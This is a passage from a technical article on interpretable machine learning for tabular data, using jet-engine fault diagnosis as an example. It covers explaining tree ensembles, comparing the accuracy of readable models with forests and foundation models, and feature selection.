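Rules can also conflict. In a dataset of crab measurements, one of the few non-medical datasets, Krishnamoorthy found two RuleFit rules with nearly the same thresholds. Each covered 38 crabs in the training data, 36 of them the same animals, but one rule had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. A reviewer can't tell from either rule alone what the model concludes about those crabs. Across the five datasets Krishnamoorthy checked for this problem, the average number of RuleFit rules that applied to a case ranged from 7 to 19. RPTE avoids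 most such conflicts by keeping each input in one tree. Nobody reviewed any of these models in the study, so it doesn't show whether having fewer rules per case helps people.

### Which findings settle a decision

Computer scientists also measure how hard a model is to audit by how long a computer needs to answer an exact question about it. One such question concerns sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs whose values fix the decision regardless of the other inputs.

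The engine in the toy example had a jump in exhaust temperature and erratic vibration. Together, those two findings are a sufficient reason for the forest's alarm, because no reading of core speed or oil pressure could cancel the alarm. The temperature jump alone is not sufficient.

Sufficient reasons also distinguish the two alarm models that had identical Shapley values. The model that requires both findings has one sufficient reason, which contains both. In the other model, each finding is a sufficient reason by itself, so the model would still raise the alarm if the other finding were absent.

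*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to check a proposed sufficient reason in different models. This is easy with a single tree. The software holds the inputs in the proposed reason fixed and looks at every leaf that a case could still reach. The reason is sufficient if all those leaves assign the same class.

For an ensemble of trees, the same check is coNP-complete. A counterexample, a case with the same chosen values but a different decision, is easy to verify once found. But no known algorithm can always rule out counterexamples quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

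A construction by Izza and Marques-Silva helps to explain where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an alarm should sound if at least one of n short rules applies:

1. Build one small tree for each rule, which votes "anomaly" when that rule applies.
2. Add n − 1 trees that always vote "anomaly".
3. The forest now has 2n − 1 trees, so an alarm needs n votes, and the constant trees supply all but one of them.

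The forest sounds the alarm exactly when at least one rule applies. Checking a sufficient reason means deciding whether a few findings guarantee that some rule in the list applies, a classic hard problem. Every tree in this forest can be tiny, so the difficulty comes from combining the trees' votes. Bassan and colleagues prove that the check stays hard even when no tree exceeds a fixed size.

Using fewer trees helps because software can then go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and discard those that contradict each other. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check easily. With 100 such trees, the number of combinations has 181 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, although a vote among three trees removes less error than a vote among 100. The advice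 does not extend to other ensembles, because even a vote between two linear models is hard to check.

With a single tree, checking a proposed reason for a prediction is easy, but finding the smallest one is still hard in the worst case.

### Why the worst case may not matter

These results cover every possible ensemble, including deliberately awkward ones. Forests trained on real data are often much easier to audit. Izza and Marques-Silva translated forests into logical formulas and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can rule out large groups of combinations at once, to find a sufficient reason from which no input could be dropped. With 100 trees of three to eight levels, this took less than a second on average for 29 of 32 datasets, and the slowest single case took about 15 seconds. But none of these datasets had more than 64 inputs, so the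 result may not hold for 810 inputs.

Checking a proposed reason doesn't require such a search in additive models with yes-or-no inputs. The software sets every input outside the reason to the value that most weakens the decision, adds up the contributions, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that software can also find the smallest sufficient reason quickly when each input has only a few possible values. They find that the same tasks are hard for EBMs with continuous inputs. Naive Bayes, which an operator can read input by input, allows the same quick check against each rival class.

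The number of inputs affects how hard these questions are to answer much more than it affects the length of a forest. If a proposed reason contains five of 20 yes-or-no indicators, the other 15 have 32,768 combinations, and a computer can run all of them through the forest. With 810 indicators, there are far too many combinations to try.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, converted forests into equivalent decision graphs. A decision graph is like a tree except that its branches can rejoin, so an ending that several branches share appears only once. Four of their 19 datasets show how much depends on the inputs:

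| Dataset | Inputs | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the equivalent graph for one class | Sufficient reasons per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 (artificial) | 10, yes-or-no | 100 | 2,904 | 22 | 4 |
| xd6 (artificial) | 9, yes-or-no | 100 | 2,858 | 43 | 5 |
| Appendicitis | 7, continuous | 100 | 1,292 | 310,011 | 6 |
| Radar returns | 34, mostly continuous | 16 | 270 | 581,795 | 761 |

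The first two forests were needlessly long versions of short rules, and they shrank to graphs that would fit on a page. The appendicitis forest has fewer inputs, but they are continuous, and its graph is 240 times the size of the forest. Having few inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a short equivalent unless each input also has few possible values, as Snecma's indicators do.

The radar forest has only 16 trees, yet an average decision has 761 sufficient reasons. An operator shown one of them would have a correct explanation but would not know whether the alarm depended on it. A list of the smallest changes that would reverse the decision may be more useful. On every dataset, reversing a decision took fewer than two input changes on average, and on 17 of the 19 datasets there were fewer than ten of these smallest changes per decision.

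Snecma's overlapping indicators would be a problem here too, because a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones. The software may therefore include some indicators in the reason that are needed only for combinations no real engine could produce.

### Simplifying the structure

A manufacturer can also start with all the inputs and simplify how the forest uses them. In *Simplifying Random Forests*, Rapp, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2019) broke a forest of 100 trees into rules, one for each path to a leaf. Every case satisfies exactly 100 of these rules, one per tree, so the rules overlap heavily.

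When Rapp and colleagues picked the rules with the best individual scores, they got near-copies that covered the same cases. They got better results by halving the weight of every case each chosen rule covered, so that the next choice favoured rules for cases not yet covered. On breast cancer data, this method matched the full forest's accuracy with about 20 rules or about 60, depending on how the rules were scored. They called the results preliminary and showed detailed figures for only one real dataset.

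*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that takes at most 25 rules from a boosted ensemble so that people can examine them by hand. But for the most compact models, R² on new data fell by a median of around 10 percent.

Extracted rules can still overlap, as they do in RuleFit. An ordered list, such as the one that CORELS found, avoids this. *RCProb* (2026) describes a program by Obregon and Jung that merges an ensemble's rules into such a list and then prunes it. But the reader of a long list has to remember that each rule applies only to cases that matched none of the earlier ones.

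Other researchers replace the forest with one tree. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest tree that gives the same output as the forest in every possible case. Finding this tree is computationally hard in the worst case, as is checking a sufficient reason. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that the tree can also be as deep as all the forest's trees combined, which would be 600 levels for 100 trees of six levels each.

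When a single tree copies a forest exactly, many of its branches contribute little to classifying real cases. Vidal and Schiffer found that pruning made such trees much simpler on six datasets without making their predictions worse. But a pruned tree is no longer an exact copy, so an auditor who approves it has not approved the forest.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to summarise a forest as a tree, a simple formula or a set of rules, using 67 datasets and 11 simulations. No method was best for every purpose. For classification, a rule extraction method called inTrees did best overall on the real datasets. A method that builds one artificial tree to resemble those in the forest gave the most compact results.

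Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a summary can closely reproduce a forest's predictions while relying on different inputs. This can easily happen when two indicators almost always agree, because the forest may use one and the summary the other. An auditor who reads the summary would be wrong about which indicator the forest depends on, and would not foresee what happens when that indicator fails.

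This objection no longer applies if the manufacturer uses the summary in place of the forest. The operator then reads the model that makes the diagnosis, and the accuracy that matters is the summary's.

### What each remedy removes

Rabenoro and colleagues made two changes at once, and the changes have different effects. The table shows the effect of each one on the forest of 100 trees with six levels. The count for naive Bayes includes one probability per indicator for each of the four classes in the engine study.

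| Model | Different findings to compare with the measurements for one engine | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, 810 indicators | Up to 600 | 38,400 conditions |
| Forest, 20 indicators | Up to 20 | 38,400 conditions |
| Naive Bayes, 810 indicators | 810 | 3,240 probabilities |
| Naive Bayes, 20 indicators | 20 | 80 probabilities |

Using fewer inputs doesn't make a random forest's vote easier to follow. Replacing the vote with a naive Bayes sum still leaves 810 findings to check, because naive Bayes uses every input it receives, so Rabenoro and colleagues needed both changes.

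Other models can reduce the inputs and simplify the structure in one step. RuleFit started with all 178 inputs of the seizure data and dropped any that appeared in none of its final rules. An engine maker could likewise give all 810 indicators to a program that builds a short rule list, without deciding beforehand which ones to discard.

Cutting the inputs still has some value for a manufacturer that keeps the forest. Twenty yes-or-no indicators give about a million possible cases, so software could run the forest on every case before the forest enters service. The software could later show an operator exactly which changes in the indicators would cancel an alarm.

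## How much accuracy a reviewable model loses

A simpler model with fewer inputs is useful only if it still catches enough faults. In the engine simulations, the small naive Bayes models were about four points less accurate than the forest, but that result covers one task and one kind of simple model. Comparisons across many datasets give a better idea of the usual loss, if they treat the competing models equally.

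### What a fair comparison needs

Rudin suspects that uneven tuning of the models' settings inflates many published accuracy gaps. It can distort a comparison even between two additive models, the EBM and IGANN, which draws its curves with small neural networks. IGANN's developers reported that it could outperform the EBM. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found the EBM ahead. They attribute the conflicting results to the earlier study's settings, which did not let the EBM use any pairs of inputs.

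A fair comparison also requires training and testing the models on the same cases. *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024) compares short yes-or-no formulas with random forests on 12 datasets, including hepatitis records that are probably the ones Breiman used. On those records, the formulas had an average error of 19.3 percent, 2.5 points lower than the 21.8 percent error of a forest trained on the same splits. Comparing the formulas with Breiman's forest, which had an error of 12.3 percent, would instead suggest a loss of seven points.

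A comparison should also state a size limit, because a single tree with a thousand leaves is no easier to review than many ensembles. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary trees to six levels, which allows at most 64 leaves. Jaakkola and colleagues limited each formula to ten inputs.

A small gap in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. On breast cancer data, the formulas were right 95.9 percent of the time and the forest 97.4 percent, a gap of 1.5 points. On road safety data, one formula was right 73.2 percent of the time and the ensembles averaged 83.2 percent, a gap of ten points. Despite the different gaps, the simpler models made a similar proportion of extra errors, 58 percent more on the breast cancer data and 60 percent more on the road safety data. These percentages don't measure the harm the errors do, which depends on whether they are missed cases or false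 alarms.

### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues believe their comparison of readable models is the most extensive so far. They started from a public collection of 450 datasets and removed the synthetic ones, those with more than two classes and a few others. This left 137 regression datasets, in which the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets. They tested nine regression methods and seven classification methods. Four methods were used for both, so the comparison covers twelve different kinds of model.

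For each dataset, they trained on half of the cases, tuned the settings on a quarter and tested on the remaining quarter, then repeated this with other splits so that every case served as test data once. They tried up to 50 combinations of settings for each method. They scored regression by R² and classification by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model identifies, and equals 1 for a perfect model.

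In the regression results, the EBM came first, followed by IGANN, symbolic regression (which searches for a short mathematical formula) and a penalised regression on powers and products of the inputs. Single trees, plain linear models and a method that predicts from the most similar past cases came last.

On classification tasks, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly on most datasets, but the results of the other five methods overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how much its classes overlap, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for most pairs of regression methods but failed for most pairs of classifiers. Engine diagnosis is a classification task, so an engineer would have to try several readable models and measure the results.

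Naive Bayes performed badly, but this is only weak evidence against Snecma's classifier, because Billa and colleagues seem to have used a version that fits a bell curve to every input. A bell curve is a poor description of yes-or-no indicators.

Billa and colleagues then tested the models on data that differed from the training data. In regression, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested on that quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while single trees and the regression on powers and products fell behind. In classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings still overlapped. This change is small compared with engine monitoring, where anomalies might make up 50 percent of the training simulations but one in 1,000 cases in service.

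Sparse models took longer to train. GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree, needed about 100 times as long as the standard algorithm, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the penalty λ. Billa and colleagues never set it below 0.01, so GOSDT would add a leaf only if that reduced error by at least one percentage point. The extra computing would cost an engine maker little, because Billa and colleagues gave every final model at most 300 seconds on one processor core, and labelling faults by hand costs far more.

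All sixteen methods in the study are readable, and it has no forest or other black box as a baseline, so it does not measure how much accuracy a readable model loses. It can still help an engineer choose which readable model to compare with an ensemble.

### Readable models against forests and boosted trees

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early result by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. A simple model can still make many more errors. Suppose that always guessing the most common class is wrong in 40 percent of cases and a complex model is wrong in 10 percent. A simple model that achieves 90 percent of this improvement is wrong in 13 percent of cases, which is 30 percent more errors than the complex model makes.

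Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used methods on 20 datasets. They tuned all of them, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Their conclusion means that a readable model isn't always less accurate, but readable models could still lose a little accuracy on average.

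The formulas of Jaakkola and colleagues are much smaller than additive models. Their program splits every numerical input at the median to make it a yes-or-no input. It then selects one to ten inputs and finds the formula that makes the fewest errors with them. Among formulas within one point of the best, it keeps the one with the fewest inputs. For a dataset on colon tissue, the usual formula was "A or B", with two inputs chosen from 5,997. It was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a random forest and 72.6 percent for XGBoost. The dataset has fewer than 100 cases, so the forest's lead over the formula is only two or three patients.

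Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tried to make a neural network readable by splitting its internal signals into separate features and looking for a short rule to describe the cases to which each feature responds most strongly. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The rules average about two conditions each. About three features were active per decision on spam data, but 115 were active on a dataset of forest types, so a reviewer would have to read about 250 conditions. The rules are also incomplete, and each one listed for an income dataset covered between 24 and 82 percent of the cases it was supposed to describe.

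The broadest evidence comes from TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, 38 of them for classification. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of all 99 entries. TabArena measures error by 1 − AUC on datasets with two classes and by other measures on the others. It also reports "improvability", which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. On the classification datasets, a tuned EBM would have to cut its error by 22.7 percent on average and a tuned random forest by 25.7 percent, so the EBM, which is the readable model, is slightly ahead.

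| Comparison | Datasets | Readable model | Compared with a random forest | Compared with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaakkola and colleagues | 12 | Formula with at most 10 yes-or-no inputs | Accuracy from 2.5 points higher (hepatitis) to about 10 lower (road safety) | Accuracy from 8 points higher (colon) to about 10 lower (road safety) |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 20 | Additive models with a curve for each input | No strict trade-off | No strict trade-off |
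| Elhadri and colleagues | 7 | Sum of 3 to 115 active features per decision | F1 from 0.047 higher to 0.004 lower | F1 from 0.002 higher to 0.064 lower |
| TabArena, in Cheng and colleagues | 38 | EBM, with a curve for each input and maps for some pairs | About 4 percent less error | About 4 percent more error |

In these results, replacing a random forest with a good additive model usually loses little or no accuracy in classification. Replacing it with a very short formula is riskier, with losses ranging from zero to ten points. The pattern was similar in the twelve-dataset audit study, where the EBM was more accurate than the forest and the shorter rule sets were slightly less accurate.

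TabArena's regression results are less favourable. The tuned EBM and the tuned forest are almost level, but both are well behind boosted trees. Linear models are far behind everything else. The benchmark has no entries for the smallest reviewable models, which are single trees, rule lists and naive Bayes.

### Foundation models have raised the upper bound

Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the most accurate models for tables. They are neural networks that learn a general method of prediction from millions of artificial tables. An engineer supplies the labelled cases together with the new ones, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training.

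*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model called Kumo Tabular. Its developers wrote a program that invents tables. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random values through it, and uses some of the results as columns. It also adds noise and missing values so that the tables resemble real ones. The largest version has about 214 million parameters and was trained on roughly 138 million of these tables. It ranks first on eight benchmarks, including TabArena.

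TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A random forest with standard settings has a rating of 1,000. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning on 64 percent of datasets, and a lead of 400 to winning on 91 percent. The last column of the table converts improvability into the AUC each model would have on a hypothetical dataset where the best model reaches 0.90 and every other model trails it by that model's average gap.

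| Model | Elo, classification | Error reduction needed to match the best | AUC if the best model has 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4.1% | 0.896 |
| Kumo Tabular, largest version | 1,920 | 5.7% | 0.894 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,391 | 19.2% | 0.876 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | 1,375 | 20.0% | 0.875 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,268 | 22.7% | 0.871 |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,151 | 25.7% | 0.865 |
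| Linear model, tuned | 1,027 | 33.1% | 0.850 |

The EBM is close to the ensembles it used to compete with but clearly behind the new leaders. In the imaginary dataset, its AUC is 0.025 lower than LimiX-2's, which is about 24 percent more error, but only 0.004 or 0.005 lower than that of boosted trees.

The best models' lead over the EBM has grown quickly. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the best single model on TabArena in June 2026 had a rating of 1,673, about 400 points above the best EBM entry. In later figures from Cheng and colleagues, the lead across all 51 datasets is about 700 points. The EBM is no less accurate than before, but comparing it only with a random forest now leaves out most of the accuracy a user gives up by choosing it.

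Elo can exaggerate small differences, however, because it counts wins regardless of their size. In *Tabra Blends*, Jia and Wang (2026) averaged the predictions of Kumo Tabular and part of LimiX-2. Their blend reached 2,064 points, 45 more than the full LimiX-2, which led the published leaderboard on November 20. But the blend's error was only 0.1 percent lower. A manufacturer deciding whether to use a readable model should therefore compare the models' errors first.

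A foundation model is harder to audit than a random forest. A forest consists of conditions that a person could read one at a time, though reading them all would take years. A foundation model contains no conditions about engines, because its parameters are the same for every task. Its output for a particular engine depends on those parameters and on all the labelled cases that the engineer supplies with it.

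Even so, these models are useful to people who don't intend to deploy one. Kumo Tabular's weights are public, and it takes about a second per 1,000 rows on a powerful graphics processor. An engineer can run it once on the same splits as a readable model and see roughly how much accuracy the readable model gives up. This makes it easier for developers to follow Rudin's milder rule, that they should report how readable and black-box models compare on the same task, whichever kind they build.

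An engine maker should still test boosted trees alongside Kumo Tabular. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends boosted trees for small tables with many categorical inputs, and for two-class tables with more than 44,000 rows. Snecma's 810 indicators are all categorical. Kumo Tabular reads at most 500 columns in one pass, so each of its 16 passes would use a different subset of the indicators. The advice about large tables may be out of date, since Kumo Tabular's eight benchmarks include tables with more than a million rows.

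### Readable versions of foundation models

Researchers have started to build readable models on top of foundation models. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a foundation model called TabICLv2 to construct a simple weighted sum for each case. Their method, TICL³, works as follows:

1. TabICLv2 predicts the class probabilities of every training case, without seeing that case's own label.
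2. The software fits one linear model to these predictions for the whole dataset.
3. For a new case, it finds the training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly.
4. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those similar cases.
5. It adds the two models together, and the resulting weights produce the prediction.

Across 386 classification tests, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 on average, and it outperformed CatBoost in 266 (69 percent). If these results hold up, a user can get a list of the contributions that produce the prediction, which SHAP does not provide, and still do better than boosted trees on most datasets.

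Nobody can review the more accurate model as a whole, because every engine gets its own weights. An auditor therefore has no fixed set of rules to approve before the system enters service. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain how the inputs affected the choice of similar cases or the fitted weights. If a finding turns out to be false, an operator can subtract its contribution, but the result is exact only if the weights stay the same. Correcting the input may lead the software to choose different similar cases and fit different weights.

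TabICLv2 is no longer among the leading models. Its classification rating on TabArena is 1,571, about 360 below LimiX-2's, so a readable version that comes within a point of TabICLv2 may be further behind the best model available. The method does not depend on TabICLv2, and a stronger foundation model might improve the readable version, but Eisenberg and colleagues' result does not establish that.

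### When the gap is small or large

The gap varies so much between datasets that averages are a poor guide to any one task. Elhadri and colleagues tested several standard models on the same seven datasets and scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
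| Customers who leave a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 |
| Types of forest | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 |

On credit risk, logistic regression performs within 0.015 of XGBoost and better than the random forest. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, so even the best model makes many errors. The small gap between logistic regression and XGBoost fits Rudin's argument that models perform more similarly when outcomes are noisy. Billa and colleagues likewise found that noise in regression data hurt nearly all their methods about equally.

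Interactions, in which the meaning of one input depends on another, have the opposite effect. Logistic regression cannot represent them, which may be why it does badly on the car ratings. A single tree scores 0.932 on the same task, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong readable model, and an engineer who tried only logistic regression would wrongly conclude that the task needed an ensemble. On hand gestures, neither simple model comes close to XGBoost.

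A shortage of data is a weaker argument for a simple model than it used to be. Complex models used to fit noise when they had few cases, which gave small models an advantage. Billa and colleagues still found that, among readable methods, symbolic regression did relatively well on small datasets and fell behind on large ones, where its bias toward short formulas kept it from using the extra data. But a foundation model has already trained on artificial tables, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the cases at hand. In June 2026, according to Codesota, the best foundation model led the best boosted trees by about 250 Elo points on TabArena's 36 small datasets.

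Expert-designed inputs tend to narrow the accuracy gap, because they already capture part of what a model would otherwise have to learn. Billa and colleagues found that all regression methods performed similarly when one input closely tracked the outcome. In classification, logistic regression compared better with other methods when a single input separated the classes well. Jaakkola and colleagues used breast cancer data with expert-designed inputs, which are ratings of cells under a microscope. One formula using only three of these ratings was right on 94.1 percent of test cases.

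When a simple model is almost as accurate as a complex one on inputs designed by experts, the experts may have captured everything that matters, or they may have removed information that the complex model could have used. Snecma's yes-or-no indicators, for example, discard the size of a change, so neither a random forest nor a small model can recover it from them. To tell which explanation is right, an engineer would have to give the complex model the original measurements.

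BeyondArena is a benchmark with 98 classification datasets, some of which test models on later periods or on new groups of cases. In Cheng and colleagues' figures for these datasets, a tuned linear model is only 22 Elo points behind a tuned random forest, so it beats the forest almost half the time. But the linear model would have to cut its error by 32 percent to match the best model, compared with 28 percent for the forest. When the linear model loses, it tends to lose by more, so it is worth testing on the actual task before relying on the average.

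### What a four-point loss costs

Whether to accept the loss of accuracy depends on the kinds of errors the models make as well as the size of the gap, because a missed fault and a needless inspection have different costs. The following example uses invented costs and error rates to show how much this matters.

Suppose a fleet produces 100,000 cases a year and one in 1,000 has a fault, so 100 have faults. The forest and the small model each detect 95 of them. The forest raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the healthy cases and the small model on 6 percent, so their accuracies are 98 and 94 percent. With faults this rare, a four-point loss in accuracy has to come almost entirely from false alarms, because missing every fault would lower accuracy by only 0.1 points.

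A needless inspection costs $1,000. Operators cannot judge the random forest's alarms, so they send all of them for inspection. They can review the small model's alarms for $20 each. They reject four out of five false alarms, but they also reject two real ones.

| | Forest | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,998 | 5,994 |
| Needless inspections after review | 1,998 | 1,199 |
| Missed faults, including wrongly rejected alarms | 5 | 7 |
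| Total cost if a missed fault costs $100,000 | $2.50 million | $2.02 million |
| Total cost if a missed fault costs $1 million | $7.00 million | $8.32 million |

If a missed fault leads to a cancelled flight and a repair for $100,000, the less accurate model saves about $480,000 a year compared with the forest. If a missed fault destroys an engine worth $1 million, the less accurate model costs $1.3 million a year more. The two models cost the same when a missed fault costs about $340,000.

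The break-even point also depends on the test data used to measure the four-point loss. Published accuracy figures often come from test data with a much higher share of faults than a real fleet. If half of the test cases are faulty, a four-point loss could mean that the small model detects 87 of 100 faults where the forest detects 95, with the same rate of false alarms. Under the same assumptions about review, the small model would miss 15 faults a year and would be cheaper only if a missed fault cost less than about $156,000.

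Most of the small model's advantage in this example comes from assuming that operators can reject its false alarms but none of the forest's. An operator who sees a list of the forest's main findings can also compare them with the measurements. If this let operators reject 26 percent of the forest's false alarms, at the same $20 per review and without rejecting any real ones, the forest would be as cheap as the small model even when a missed fault costs only $100,000.

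## What is lost with the discarded inputs

If an engine maker cuts 810 indicators to 20 so that operators can read them, average accuracy may barely change, but one of the discarded indicators may have been the only one that detected a rare fault. Small changes in the training data also tend to change which inputs are selected, and selection can make the final model overconfident.

### How software chooses inputs

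There are about 5 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 indicators out of 810, so software cannot try them all. A filter ranks the inputs by a statistic before anyone fits the final model. A wrapper fits the model on different subsets of inputs and keeps the subset that works best.

Many filters use mutual information, which measures how much an input's value reduces uncertainty about the class on average:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

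The sum covers every combination of an input value x and a class y, and P(x, y) is the share of cases that have both. If the input is unrelated to the class, P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y), so every logarithm is zero. The sum is measured in bits. When half of all engines are faulty, an indicator that always matches the fault carries one bit, while an indicator that is positive for 60 percent of faulty engines and 40 percent of healthy ones carries only 0.029 bits.

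Ranking by mutual information ignores overlap between inputs. A filter called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) adds inputs one at a time and subtracts the overlap:

score of X = I(X; Y) − average of I(X; Z) over the inputs Z already chosen

Suppose the software has already chosen an F-test. A looser version of the same test carries 0.38 bits about the class but shares 0.70 bits with the chosen one, so its score is −0.32. A U test carries 0.25 bits about the class and shares 0.05 with the F-test, so it scores 0.20 and the software picks it next. The penalty is the average overlap with the inputs already chosen, so a near-copy of one input in a list of 20 loses only a twentieth of its overlap with that input. This may help explain how near-copies got into the list of 23 indicators that Snecma's engineers chose with mRMR.

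A wrapper can detect harmful overlap directly, because it raises the model's error rate. Langley and Sage (2013) give a small example in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, which first appeared in 1994. A case is positive if at least two of three findings are present. If all combinations are equally common, naive Bayes learns this rule perfectly. If the data also include an exact copy of one finding, that finding counts as much as the other two together, so the classifier gives even odds whenever the copied finding disagrees with both of the others. This happens in two of the eight possible cases, one positive and one negative. A classifier that always breaks ties the same way will get one of them wrong, however much data it has.

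Langley and Sage's remedy was a forward search, which starts with no inputs and keeps adding the one that improves accuracy most, until any addition would reduce accuracy. The search clearly improved naive Bayes on three tasks where it had done worse than a decision tree, and did not make it worse on three others. A backward search starts with all the inputs and removes the least useful one at each step.

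The cost of selection depends on the number of training cases, N, and the number of inputs, P:

| Method | Approximate steps | With 3,000 cases and 814 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information filter | N × P | 2.4 million |
| mRMR, or a wrapper for naive Bayes | N × P² | 2.0 billion |
| Wrapper for a model that needs retraining for every subset | N × P³ or more | 1.6 trillion |

Wrappers are relatively cheap for naive Bayes because adding an input only adds one term to the score of each class.

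### What each extra indicator buys

In 2015, Rabenoro and colleagues compared ten ways to select from 814 engine indicators as inputs for a naive Bayes classifier. They used 6,000 simulated signals for training and another 6,000 for testing. For each method, they fitted the classifier on half of the training signals and used the other half to decide which indicators to keep.

| Method | Indicators kept | Test error |
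|---|---|---|
| mRMR filter | 19 | 14.4% |
| Backward search | 27 | 13.1% |
| Forward search | 136 | 12.4% |
| Best two-way search (backward, then forward, repeated) | 122 | 11.7% |
| Mutual-information filter | 422 | 13.9% |

An engine maker can use these results to see how much accuracy more indicators add. Going from 19 indicators to 27 raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, which means about 76 fewer errors on the test signals. Adding another 95 raises it by 1.4 points, or about 84 fewer errors. On average, the first eight added indicators prevent nine or ten errors each, while the next 95 prevent less than one each. If an operator can handle 30 findings, the 27 indicators from the backward search provide almost half of the total improvement.

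The estimates of how much accuracy is lost with fewer inputs are approximate, because each list comes from a separate search and the 27 indicators are not the 19 plus eight others. Some of the improvement comes from a better search, which adds no work for the operator.

The mutual-information filter had the worst trade-off between accuracy and number of inputs, since it kept 422 indicators and still made more errors than the backward search did with 27. Near-copies of a high-ranking indicator also rank high, so the filter selects many of them before it selects an indicator that adds new information.

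Rabenoro and colleagues also found a problem with wrappers that count errors. Many indicators change no classifications when the search adds them, or change the same ones, so the error count cannot rank them. They recommend using the average probability that naive Bayes assigns to the wrong classes instead. This lowered the test error in all four types of search, but by only 0.01 points in one of them. It also made every list longer, and the backward search kept 86 indicators instead of 27. An engine maker with a limit of 30 indicators might therefore do better to count errors.

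### The exact solution for naive Bayes

*Naive Feature Selection* (Askari, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, 2019) proves that software can find the best k inputs for naive Bayes without a search if all the inputs are binary. The best inputs are the ones that make the training data most probable under the model. A discarded input gets the same probability in every class, so it doesn't affect the comparison between classes.

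The solution is simple because naive Bayes treats inputs as independent within each class. The logarithm of the probability of the training data is then a sum with a separate part for each input. Keeping an input raises its part by:

gain = sum over all n training cases of log₂ [P(b | class) / P(b)] = n × I(X; Y)

Here b is the input's value in each case. The gain from an input does not depend on which others the model keeps, so the exact solution is to rank the inputs by mutual information and keep the top k. This is the same ranking that did so badly in the engine comparison. If ten indicators are exact copies of the best one, it places them all above every other input.

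The method is still useful where inputs overlap less. On five collections of text, a version for word counts was about as accurate as much slower methods. Askari and colleagues trained it in under 15 seconds on a dataset with about 12 million inputs. An engineer could use it for engine indicators after grouping the near-copies and keeping one from each group.

### How selection drops rare faults

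Mutual information also depends on how common a fault is. Suppose almost half of 5,000 training cases are healthy, almost half have a common fault and five have a rare one. The table compares three indicators, first with every case weighted equally and then with each of the three classes given the same total weight.

| Indicator | Bits, cases counted equally | Bits, classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
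| Perfect detector of the rare fault | 0.011 | 0.918 |
| Weak indicator of the common fault, positive in 60% of those cases, 40% of healthy ones and half of the rare ones | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Useless indicator, positive at random in half of all other cases and by luck in all five rare ones | 0.001 | 0.252 |

When every case counts equally, the weak indicator scores more than twice as high as the perfect detector. A filter that keeps only one of them would drop the only input that can identify the rare fault. This ranking depends on the mix of training cases. If the common fault affected only one case in 100, the weak indicator would carry about 0.001 bits and the detector would rank higher.

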